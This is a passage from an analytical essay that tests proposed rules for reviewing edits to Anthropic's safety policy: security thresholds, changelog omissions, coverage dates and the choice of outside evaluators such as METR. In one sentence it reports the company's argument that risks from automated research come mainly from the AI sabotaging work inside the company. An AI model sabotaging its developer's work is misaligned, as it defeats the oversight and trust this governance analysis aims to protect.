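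The edit gets a "yes" to question 2, because it reduces a required safeguard, and to question 5, because it removes a group of possible thieves from the standard. It needed outside approval, preferably from a government institute that knows how thieves recruit insiders. Anthropic offered no replacement safeguard that would have moved the edit to a lower path, but argued that dangerous users were more likely to get round a model's filters than to steal the model, and that the risks from automated research came mainly from the AI sabotaging work inside the company. An approver might have accepted this for amateurs with biological weapons, but might also have pointed out that the standard still covered criminal gangs, which could get in by using an employee's account.

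If Anthropic had proposed the edit on 14 May, the 37 days would have ended on 20 June, about four weeks after the launch. Until then, Opus 4 would have needed protections that met the old text. The policy already allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, so Anthropic might not have had to postpone the launch.

If the label had determined the path, this edit would have gone into the log. Version 3.4 has a much longer list of changes, some of which really are routine. Another change from the same period was hard to see in the company's summary. When Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned an early promise about the next safety level. The outlet later added that the version history didn't explicitly highlight the change, but a marked-up copy linked from it did.

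Even more changes can go unnoticed in a rewrite. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new text "before any changes take effect", but by version 3.1 it could publish "prior to or on" the effective date. The changelog entries for 3.0 and 3.1 omit this change. The difference may be only a day, but the edit changed the rules for revising the framework, so the answer to question 8 would have been "yes".

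### Where careful readers would disagree

The rules already proposed settle some of the disputes in this example, but not all of them.

| Dispute | One reading | Another reading | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the threshold changes one edit or two? | One, because they serve the same purpose. | Two, because the company could adopt either alone. | The test for separate edits: two |
| Do they weaken the promise to delay development? | No, its wording is the same. | Yes, it will apply later. | "Unclear" counts as "yes". |
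| Does the coverage date shrink what the policy covers? | No, the next report will include the new model. | Yes, the current report leaves it out. | "Unclear" counts as "yes", unless the checker publishes a convincing reason for "no". |
| Can the 200-employee edit go in the log? | Yes, the hidden details are sensitive. | No, they may only be trade secrets. | No existing rule |

In the second dispute, Anthropic could avoid the extra approver by keeping the old threshold for its promises to delay and using the new one everywhere else. Its choice would also show whether it wanted a better measurement or fewer obligations.

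The last dispute shows that the table of paths has a rule for a doubtful answer but none for a doubtful condition. An edit should stay where it is if nobody can tell whether it meets a condition for moving down, and should move up if nobody can tell whether it meets a condition for moving up. The 200-employee edit would then stay on advance notice until the company explained what it was hiding.

Judging by the coverage date, the table seems too strict about delays. Its row on coverage is meant for edits that remove safeguards from a model, but it also applies to an edit that mostly makes a report older. A developer could send such an edit to advance notice if it delays coverage by no more than a month and doesn't postpone any outside review. Anthropic's edit still wouldn't qualify, because it postpones an outside review.

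Another difficulty appears only when someone reads the revision as a whole. Four of the five listed changes could weaken outside scrutiny of risk reports. The new threshold makes compulsory review rarer, the coverage date can postpone it, splitting the work lets each reviewer see less, and fewer employees can complain about redactions. Read literally, the rule on linked edits would require outside approval for all four, because the combination gets a "yes" to question 1. But the rule is meant to catch problems that separate screening misses, so it should move an edit up only when the combination produces a new "yes" or meets a new condition for moving up. Neither happens here, though the people who approve the threshold should still see the other three changes.

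The choice of evaluator could also cause a dispute. METR is the obvious candidate to evaluate the threshold change, but it also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and a narrower threshold means fewer compulsory reviews. Under the conflict-of-interest rule, a substitute decides when an edit would reduce an approver's own powers. Readers could disagree about whether this covers METR, which has no right to those reviews and so arguably has no power to lose. Using the substitute is safer, provided that it understands the evidence as well as METR does. If it doesn't, METR should advise and the substitute should decide.
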